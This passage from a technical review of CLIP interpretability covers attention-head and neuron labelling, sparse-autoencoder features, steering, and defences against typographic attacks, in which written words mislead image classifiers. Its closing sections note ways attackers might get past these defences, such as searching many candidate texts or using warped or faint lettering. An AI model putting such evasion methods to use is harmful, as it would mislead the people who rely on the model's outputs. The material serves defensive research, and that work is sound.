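| Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |

The sentences describing the counting head mention both groups of people and numbers. This resembles Goh's multimodal neurons, which respond to both a thing and its name, but the sentences alone don't show that the head responds to both groups and numbers. Basile and colleagues also found heads for letters in the late layers, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).

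TextSpan returns only sentences, so a person still has to choose a label for each head, such as "shape". *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a score for how well a head's sentences fit a single label. Many heads would probably score poorly, since Gandelsman and colleagues found that not every head has a clear role. They suggest that some heads may not correspond to any one property, some may make sense only in combination with others, or the pool of candidate sentences may lack the right ones.

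Researchers can check each patch's contribution against the picture. In one photograph, support for the sentence "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the patches that showed the Eiffel Tower. When the team used patch contributions to separate objects from their backgrounds, they classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six earlier methods.

### Neurons that act through later heads

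The small networks contain most of a vision transformer's neurons, but they add little to the embedding directly. Switching one neuron off doesn't reveal much either, because many neurons carry the same information and the others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured what a neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect is

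$$\boldsymbol{\phi}_n=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}_n\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds when it is active. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

In a 12-layer CLIP model, averaging out these effects for all the neurons in one late layer lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 per cent. Averaging the neurons' activations, which allowed later layers to compensate, lowered it only to 52.3 per cent. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images.

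The team could replace each neuron's effect with a single direction in the shared space without losing much accuracy, whereas in the ResNet that Bu and Gandelsman studied, each neuron-head pair needed its own direction. The team then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few common English words or image descriptions.

Many neurons combined unrelated ideas. The first four words for one were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its image descriptions included a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Others combined things that often occur together, such as "snowy", "frost" and "advent". The "motorhome" neuron resembles Goh's conjoined neurons, and the "snowy" neuron resembles a topic feature.

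An accidental link of this kind can cause errors. If a neuron that counts as evidence for cars also responds to something unrelated, adding that thing to a picture of a horse should make CLIP more likely to classify the picture as a car. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for such overlaps and used an image generator to produce pictures that combined the true object with the unrelated things. CLIP then classified each picture into one of two categories. The table shows how many of 100 pictures it got wrong, averaged over three runs.

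| True object and wrong answer | Overlaps found from the neurons | From random neurons | From words similar to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog, deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird, frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship, truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship, automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, and for birds and frogs the advantage over similar words was no larger than the variation between runs. But the neurons' descriptions predicted errors that descriptions of random neurons did not, so at least some of the odd combinations reflect how CLIP classifies pictures.

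### Sparse autoencoders

If one neuron stands for both yachts and cabriolets, neurons may be the wrong units to describe. One explanation is that a network represents more ideas than it has neurons, so each idea is a direction spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many ideas. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a layer's output $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+a_1\mathbf{v}_1+a_2\mathbf{v}_2+\dots+a_m\mathbf{v}_m$$

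where the vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$, called features, are the same for every image, and $a_j$ measures how active feature $j$ is. There are far more features than entries in $\mathbf{x}$, but training forces nearly all the activations to be zero for any given image. The network thus has to describe each image with a small selection from a large set. Nobody tells it which features to learn.

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a finished CLIP model. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead builds the sparsity into CLIP's own training.

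Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders on the class token's final state, with 30,000 features of which 64 could be active at once. They labelled each feature by finding the images that activated it most, averaging their embeddings in a separate, smaller CLIP model, and picking the closest of 21,000 ImageNet category names. The features of ViT-L/14 received 5,363 different labels, while a standard statistical method that finds the main directions of variation produced fewer than 500 labels. Most features had low "clarity", meaning that the images that activated them most did not look much alike. Features with stronger activations tended to be clearer.

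### What a feature contributes to one prediction

A feature can be very active without affecting the answer. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimated how much the score $y$ for an image and a prompt would fall if they set one feature to zero:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Because the score is a cosine, this is approximately proportional to

$$a_j\left[\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{t})-\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{e})\,\cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{t})\right]$$

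where $\mathbf{t}$ is the prompt's embedding, $\mathbf{e}$ is the image's, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ now stands for the feature after CLIP has mapped it into the shared space. An older method, the logit lens, uses only the first cosine. The second part matters because a feature that points the same way as the whole image embedding only makes the embedding longer, which leaves the cosine unchanged. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.20 with the prompt and 0.80 with the image, and the image has a cosine of 0.28 with the prompt. The bracket is then 0.20 − 0.224, so the feature slightly lowers the score, although the logit lens would count it in the prompt's favour.

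The team tested the estimates by switching off the highest-ranked features one by one. This lowered the scores faster than switching off features chosen by the logit lens or at random.

They then looked for features that contributed to wrong answers. For each ImageNet category, they measured how much each feature usually contributed when the picture really belonged to that category. They flagged a feature if its contribution to a high score for some other picture was more than three standard deviations above this usual level. After checking the flagged features by hand, they sorted the cases for ViT-B/16 into four groups:

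| Source of the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| A word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| A compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Written text in the picture | 21 |
| Misleading associations in the data | 57 |

These numbers count problems, not misclassified pictures, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs. The first two groups come largely from the prompt. The image encoder may represent a construction crane well, but the prompt "crane" matches it even when the category is the bird. Longer category names helped with these cases, and combining them with sentence templates also helped with written text, but neither affected the misleading associations.

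The written-text cases occurred in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no text added to deceive a model. In ViT-L/14, the team also found features for image captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0", none of which are ImageNet categories.

### Steering CLIP with features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32. To see what a feature does, they set it to a high value throughout the image and measured how this changed CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words.

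A feature's score is the sum of the squared changes in each word's probability. The score is about 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word, and $10\times(1/10)^2$, or 0.1, if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. In a late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of these made CLIP answer "dragon". A different feature, labelled "apache", spread the probability over helicopter-related words, such as "aviation" and "rescue".

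Features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the layer's original neurons, mainly because there are 64 times as many features as neurons. Each test used a quarter of the features or neurons, about 12,300 and 190 respectively, so the average neuron gave access to more words than the average feature.

The high value also limits what the experiment can show. Joseph and colleagues raised the features until further increases made no difference, and that level may be far above anything a real picture produces. The experiment shows that the "dragon" feature can make CLIP output "dragon", but not how much CLIP relies on that feature when a picture shows a dragon. Dreyer's team used a measure better suited to that question.

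### Does the vocabulary determine the answer?

All these descriptions depend on a list of words or sentences that researchers chose, and most also depend on CLIP's text encoder. TextSpan can't find a property that no sentence in its pool mentions, and the team had added sentences about patterns they already expected. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names each sparse autoencoder feature after the closest English word, even when the match is poor. To avoid this, *From Colors to Classes* (2025) leaves a neuron unlabelled if no word matches it well enough.

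A name can also be incomplete. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, give the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the list contains only "red" and "apple", the closest word will leave out either the fruit or the color. Using a separate CLIP model for the labels, as Dreyer's team did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because that model may have learned the same ambiguities.

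There is also no agreed way to check whether a feature makes sense to people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common measures of interpretability for sparse autoencoders on several vision models. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score the team had validated in a study with people. Gentile and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different features, which makes it harder to treat any one set as the concepts CLIP uses.

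Gandelsman and colleagues tested their sentences by keeping only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could describe and replacing everything else with its average. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 72.77 per cent, and the ChatGPT sentences worked better than common words or random directions. The sentences together therefore cover most of what CLIP needs for ImageNet. Each sentence may still not be the right name for its direction, because 60 directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible might do well whatever their names.

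Comparing images with each other tests a head's role without using words. When the team searched for similar images using only the colour head's contribution, they found images with similar colours. When they searched with the counting head, starting from a picture of two objects, they found other pictures of two objects. They showed only selected examples, but in those the head's role did not depend on the sentences.

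A stronger test is to use the names to predict what happens when a component is removed. The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a bird on a mismatched background. The team removed the image-specific contributions of the heads they had labelled as representing places. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background was hardest.

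| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, the improvement was far larger than the best improvement from random heads. In the other two models, the names gave an advantage of only about five or six percentage points.

Gentile and colleagues repeated the test with finer units. They split each head's matrix $W$ into separate directions and described each direction with a combination of concepts. A direction in one head matched "pink red" and "red telephone", while a direction in another matched "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Their method uses only the model's weights, so the choice of images can't bias the descriptions, but the choice of vocabulary can. Using only the descriptions, a language model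 picked out the directions related to backgrounds. Removing these raised the accuracy for the hardest combination from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1 per cent. The descriptions must therefore have contained information about what the directions do.

Sparse autoencoder features worked less well on this dataset. Joseph and colleagues raised accuracy on the hardest combination from 22.4 to only 24.6 per cent, or to 36.6 per cent if they accepted somewhat worse results on the other combinations. They suspect that properties spread across the image, such as backgrounds, become mixed with other information as the image passes through the layers.

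Changing the picture is another way to test whether a feature's name is accurate. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a medical CLIP model. A feature that seemed to represent a red tint counted as evidence against melanoma. When they made the pictures redder, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent on melanomas and rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent on other skin lesions, as expected if the feature represents redness. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction for redness. After that, reddening the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21.

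Joseph and colleagues found the features relevant to written text without naming them, so no vocabulary influenced the choice. They compared each feature's activation on photographs with and without an added word, selected those that were much more active when the word was there, and included others that pointed in similar directions. They selected 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs of labelled objects from 54 to 79 per cent, and on two other collections of typographic attacks from 66 to 72 and from 63 to 67 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The method doesn't show whether a feature responds to lettering in general, to a particular spelling or to what a word means.

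## The attention heads that pass on written words

The features that Joseph and colleagues switched off came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity but is not part of CLIP. *Dyslexify*, by Lorenz Hufe and colleagues, instead identifies a small set of attention heads within CLIP that carry written words from the image patches to the class token. Switching those heads off made CLIP harder to mislead. A 2025 version of the paper was titled *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, and *Dyslexify* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

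### When the word reaches the class token

The team used ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each picture, so that each had one label for the object and another for the word. At each layer of five CLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, they trained one linear probe on the class token to identify the object and another to identify the word.

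The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was right more than 99 per cent of the time at the last layer of every model.

This probe could tell the 100 words apart by their letters alone, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents their meaning. The probe also read only the class token, so the sharp rise in accuracy shows when information about the word reaches the position that becomes the image embedding. The patches may hold that information much earlier.

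Hufe and colleagues also compared the probes' accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Attention tended to raise the accuracy of both probes, while the small networks that process each position separately tended to lower it, so they looked for the cause in the attention heads.

### Scoring one head

For each position, a head's attention weights add up to 1. The class token's weights are divided between the class token itself and the image patches. The Typographic Attention Score ignores the first part and measures what share of the rest goes to patches that contain text. If $a_t(x)$ is the weight on patch $t$ of image $x$, the score of a head is

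$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}a_t(x)}{\sum_{\text{all }t}a_t(x)}$$

Here is the calculation for one head and three images, with invented weights.

| Image | Weight on class token | Weight on text patches | Weight on other patches | Share on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06/0.10 = 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27/0.30 = 0.90 |

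The score is 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.90 = 2.25, an average of 0.75 per image. The team used 10,000 photographs that contained little writing and added words across the bottom two rows of patches. ViT-B has 14 rows, so a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.14. Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers that contain these heads.

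The score has two weaknesses. It measures where a head attends, but not what information it passes on. And because the words were always at the bottom of the picture, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score well.

### Choosing which heads to switch off

The selection step partly makes up for this because it keeps a head on the list only if switching it off helps. The procedure goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest and measures accuracy on clean and attacked training pictures each time. Suppose a model starts with 80.0 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 52.0 per cent on attacked ones (these numbers are also invented).

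| Next head | Attacked accuracy without it | Clean accuracy without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.0% | 79.9% | Switch it off |
| Second | 56.8% | 79.9% | Skip it, since attacked accuracy did not rise |
| Third | 61.0% | 79.5% | Switch it off |
| Fourth | 63.0% | 78.9% | Stop, since clean accuracy is more than 1 point below the start |

The search also ends after ten skips in a row. It can miss useful heads because it stops at the first one that breaks the 1-point limit, even if a later head would do no harm.

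"Switching off" a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still works at all other positions.

The procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the larger models. By the paper's count, the largest share was 10.1 per cent, for 29 of 288 heads in ViT-L. That count is based on 12 heads in each of the 24 layers, but ViT-L has 16 per layer, which would make the share 7.6 per cent.

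### Turning the heads up and down

An attention head's weights must go somewhere even when a picture contains nothing relevant to that head. In the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, they seem to go to the class token. This head gave more weight to the patches when a word had been added to the picture. Among ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs, it gave a lot of weight to the patches of some and little to those of others, and the team found watermarks and copyright tags in the first group. The total weight on the patches separated attacked pictures from ordinary ones fairly well. In pairs with one of each, it was higher for the attacked picture 88.7 per cent of the time.

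The team used this behaviour for a causal test. In the selected heads, they fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the remainder:

$$a_{\text{class}}=\alpha,\qquad a_t'=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_n}$$

For image 1 in the example above, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 would lower the weight on the text patches from 0.45 to 0.15. Setting it to 0.1 would raise that weight to 0.675.

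The higher $\alpha$ was, the less effective the attacks were. Written words therefore affect CLIP's answer partly through these heads, although earlier layers may already have recognised the letters.

### Gains on attacked pictures

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100 before and after the team switched off the selected heads.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked pictures | Clean pictures |
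|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as 1 point on clean pictures. By comparison, Materzyńska's "forget to spell" projection lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 6.4 points.

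The team had chosen the heads using other pictures from the same dataset, so photographs of real objects with handwritten notes are a more independent test. On three collections of these photographs, accuracy rose by between 9.4 and 31.1 points, depending on the model and the collection. On some other subjects, accuracy fell by more than the 1-point limit. ViT-L lost 1.7 points at telling types of aircraft apart and 1.2 points at naming dishes.

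### A learned word in the prompt

Hufe's team compared their method with one that leaves the image encoder unchanged. That method, from Azuma and Matsui's *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), adds one artificial word to the prompt, directly before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The word is a single vector with no spelling, which the text encoder receives like any other word. Training adjusts only that vector.

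The training loss has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first part is the usual classification loss on attacked pictures, which falls when the prompts with the prefix identify the object despite the written word. The second part penalises any change the prefix makes to the probabilities on clean pictures.

With a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy on photographs of labelled objects from 46.8 to 64.5 per cent. On ten datasets with text added by computer, it raised the average from 34.6 to 44.2 per cent. Average accuracy on the clean versions of those datasets fell only from 61.6 to 60.9 per cent. Materzyńska's projection did nearly as well on the real photographs, at 63.6 per cent, but reduced the average on the clean versions to 49.5 per cent.

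The prefix can't change the image embedding, so its success shows that the embedding of an attacked picture still contains a good deal of information about the object. The prefix may work by moving each prompt away from the letters of the class name and towards the object.

Azuma and Matsui also created RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 pictures containing misleading words, in 100 categories. Hufe and colleagues compared the two defences on ViT-L using RTA-100, Materzyńska's 180 photographs and a third collection, PAINT.

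| Pictures | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Materzyńska's photographs | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Clean food | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Clean aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of the three attacked collections, but its lead on one of them, PAINT, comes from only five of 110 photographs. Defense-Prefix led by 40 of 180 on Materzyńska's photographs. It also improved accuracy on clean ImageNet-100, probably because it had been trained on pictures from that dataset, but lost more accuracy than Dyslexify on aircraft. For this model, the results don't clearly favour either method.

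### Written words on skin lesions

Some medical models are built from CLIP and are also misled by written words. Hufe's team tested WhyLesionCLIP, which is based on ViT-L and classifies photographs of skin lesions. They digitally added misleading diagnoses to the photographs, then selected heads with the same procedure, but measured accuracy on lesions.

| Photographs | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after |
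|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (benign or malignant) | 77.8% → 77.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% → 84.4% | 62.1% → 81.4% |
| BCN20k (eight diagnoses) | 32.0% → 32.5% | 19.7% → 26.5% |
| HAM10k (seven diagnoses) | 35.7% → 40.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

On the melanoma photographs, the written words lowered the model's accuracy by 22 points, and switching off the heads restored 19.3 of them. Accuracy on clean photographs also rose slightly on three of the four datasets. The test gives little indication of how often misleading text appears on real medical photographs. Even without an attack, the model was poor at distinguishing seven or eight diagnoses.

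A related model for X-rays represented written words more clearly than the skin model did. X-ray images often carry markers such as "R" for the right side, and Hufe's team suggests that the writing in a medical model's training images affects how easily written words mislead it.

### Finding the heads with random directions

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures, because it measures accuracy after each candidate head. A group at the University of Virginia published two methods in 2026 that mostly avoid labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) described the first in July, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. It uses both what a head passes on and where the head attends.

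Take any direction $\mathbf{u}$ in the space of a head's outputs. Let $V_j$ be how much of that direction patch $j$ offers, and $a_j$ the head's attention to the patch. The head passes on the weighted sum $F=a_1V_1+a_2V_2+\dots$. If $s_j$ is the raw score that the softmax turns into $a_j$, then raising it slightly changes $F$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(V_j-F)$$

The attention weights must add up to 1, so more attention to one patch means less to the rest. Attending more to a patch therefore raises $F$ only if that patch contributes more than the current average.

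Suppose two heads each give half of their attention to a patch with text and half to a patch without. In the first head, the text patch has a value of 0.8 and the patch without text has a value of 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the text patch contributes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. In the second head, both patches have a value of 0.5, so the text patch contributes zero. Dyslexify's score would be 0.5 for both heads, although only the first passes on anything specific to the text.

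The method keeps the positive contributions, averages them over the text patches and over the other patches, and computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{average for text}}{\text{average for text}+\text{average for the rest}}$$

Learning meaningful directions takes a sparse autoencoder and a lot of computation, so the team simply drew them at random, 16 for every dimension of the head's output. In ViT-B, that makes 1,024 directions per head. They argue that some of these should line up with something meaningful. If one direction in 200 did (an invented figure), the chance of finding at least one would be

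$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{1024}\approx 99.4\%$$

This argument explains less than it seems to, because the final score averages over all the directions, not just those that happen to fit the argument. A simpler reading is that the average reflects how much a head's output depends on the text patches, regardless of what the directions mean.

The team scored the heads in the last fifth of the layers and selected those more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer. This used 1,280 pictures and took 7.5 to 46 seconds per model. They then set $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token attended only to itself. These are the averages for five CLIP models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, where "edited photographs" are ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other realistic text.

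| Method | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT | Edited photographs | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, with little data | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

For this comparison, Liu, Ye and colleagues computed Dyslexify's attention scores from the same small set of pictures. When the comparison instead uses the results Hufe's team obtained from the full ImageNet-100 training set, the lead shrinks to 3.2 points on RTA-100, 8.0 on Materzyńska's photographs and 2.5 on PAINT, with the same clean accuracy.

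### Heads for words and heads for objects

In November 2026, the same group published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which replaces the random directions with learned ones. The team trained a separate encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, for each late head so that no feature could mix the outputs of two heads.

They then sorted the heads by two scores, the text score from the July study and Dreyer's clarity measure. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature most strongly. One feature responded to Siamese cats, and its images looked alike. Features for lettering had low clarity because they responded to product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little else in common.

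In the late layers, heads with a high text score tended to have low clarity. This pattern held in all 29 late layers across the five models, although no single layer has enough heads to be convincing alone. The team calls heads at the high-text, low-clarity extreme lexical and those at the opposite extreme semantic, and leaves the many in between unclassified.

Finding heads through clarity requires no labels or added text. The table again shows averages for five models. Starting accuracy was lower on this study's version of Materzyńska's photographs, so the figures in that column can't be compared directly with those from July.

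| Heads selected by | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT | Edited photographs | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Clarity | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Text score | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| Clarity, only when needed | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% | 81.4% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Materzyńska's photographs. On clean pictures, ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points when the team selected heads by clarity, which was worse than the average loss.

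The last row shows a way to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The team measured how large each selected head's output usually is on pictures without text, and switched the head off only when its output on a new picture exceeded that level by a set margin. That loss was then only 0.4 points for ViT-bigG, but its accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs was 74.4 per cent instead of 83.1.

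To check whether switching off any late heads would help, the team also switched off 20 random sets of the same size in each model. On the edited photographs, this changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, while switching off the heads selected by clarity raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Switching off the random sets also lowered accuracy on clean pictures far more, by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average. The choice of heads therefore matters, although in ViT-bigG the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected set on the edited photographs.

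The learned features may not be necessary for this. When the team switched off heads one at a time, a direct calculation without any learned features predicted the effects better than the text score did. Its correlation with the effects was 0.65 in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for the text score. Clarity did best in ViT-B, at 0.71, and about as well as the direct calculation in ViT-H, but it depended on having separate features for each head.

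### Lettering or meaning

Despite their name, the "lexical" heads respond to anything that looks like writing, readable or not. The November study tested this by recomputing the text scores with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking) and remained similar in ViT-H (0.79).

In ViT-B, plain or blank borders gave a ranking of the heads that predicted their effects about as well as the ranking from real words did. Some of its "lexical" heads may therefore respond to the edges of a picture in general, where the team had put the text. In ViT-H, borders without writing gave a much worse ranking.

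Individual features within the heads can be more specific. The team added 100 different words to a set of pictures. For 69 per cent of the text features in one late layer of ViT-B, at least five of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly had the same word on them. The features may be responding to spelling, so this doesn't show that the heads carry what the words mean.

The same experiment showed a weakness in the clarity score. When the test pictures contained only five different words, the score's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar embeddings, so the lettering features appeared to respond to pictures of the same kind. The score remained useful when the team compared the images using DINOv2's embeddings, which are less affected by shared words.

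### Text that takes another route

All these defences for CLIP protect only the class token. The patches still contain the written word at the last layer, and many systems that answer questions about images pass the patches to a language model. Hufe and colleagues name LLaVA as an example and acknowledge that their method may help such systems less.

The language model can then read the word. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes heads in such systems that concentrate on the patches with text and guide the answer. It treats them as separate from the heads that copy words from a written prompt, but *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the two sets overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Either way, removing heads for the class token in the image encoder would not affect this second stage of reading.

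The Virginia group adapted its method by setting the selected heads to zero at every position of the image encoder. On multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, Liu, Ye and colleagues report average gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points for three Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 and 1.7 for two Gemma 3 models, and at most 0.2 for two InternVL3.5 models. These gains are small compared with those in CLIP. In the November study, switching off random heads in a Gemma 3 model worked as well as switching off the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, and the results differed only on the hard questions.

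### A model that can't read

Switching off the heads also removes CLIP's ability to read written words, which people may want. Hufe's team measured this by asking CLIP to pick the right word for a picture of text from a short list. They also tried a much simpler defence, in which a separate program finds and blurs the text in a picture before CLIP receives it.

| Model | Reading accuracy, before → after | Attacked ImageNet-100, heads off | Attacked ImageNet-100, text blurred |
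|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The models' reading scores fell by between 12 and 31 points, so they are unsuitable for tasks that depend on signs or labels. They could still read many of the words, so text also reaches the class token by routes other than the selected heads. The Virginia group did not measure how much its methods impaired reading.

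Experiments on larger systems also suggest that reading depends on parts that other abilities don't need. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* used test images from brain research to find units that respond selectively to written words. Switching these units off impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact, and switching off random units did not have this effect.

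Blurring the text worked better than removing heads in every model and changed accuracy on clean pictures by less than 0.3 points. But it has to run on every picture, while the search for heads happens once per model. Hufe's team argues that their method is valuable partly because it explains the failure, which blurring can't do.

None of these tests included an attacker who knows about the defence. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because text can't be optimised by following gradients. But Qraitem and colleagues found effective text by trying many candidates, and an attacker could do the same against a model without its reading heads. According to the November study, heavily warped or very faint lettering might get past its defence.

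*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) also changes the picture instead of the model, so it can be used with systems whose internal parts are not public. It finds the text most likely to affect the answer to a question and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with a different irrelevant word in each. It then decides on an answer by checking whether the system responds consistently to the copies. The paper reports that, across four systems, this recovered 67.9 to 75.0 per cent of cases and did harm in 0.5 to 1.1 per cent.

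## Word order, attributes and relations

A typographic attack sets one word against one object. Testing the strongest of the three claims about CLIP, that it combines concepts, requires pictures and captions with several parts that could be rearranged. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" name the same colours and shapes, so a model that detects only which concepts are present can't tell them apart. Researchers call this weakness bag-of-words behaviour, and they call the missing ability, matching each colour to its shape, attribute binding.

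### Two pictures and two captions

Four specialists wrote 400 pairs of captions for *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). The captions in each pair use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The specialists chose a photograph for each caption, and the models scored all four combinations of caption and photograph.

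The text score counts the pairs in which each photograph matches its own caption better than the other caption. The image score counts the pairs in which each caption matches its own photograph better than the other photograph. The group score counts the pairs that meet both conditions.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
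| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

None of the models reached the chance level for the group score. It may seem odd that CLIP did worse than random scores, but this doesn't mean that it prefers the wrong pairings. Let $\mathbf{t}_1$ and $\mathbf{t}_2$ be the caption embeddings and $\mathbf{i}_1$ and $\mathbf{i}_2$ the image embeddings. A model passes the group test only if

$$(\mathbf{t}_1-\mathbf{t}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{i}_1-\mathbf{i}_2)$$

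is larger than the absolute values of both

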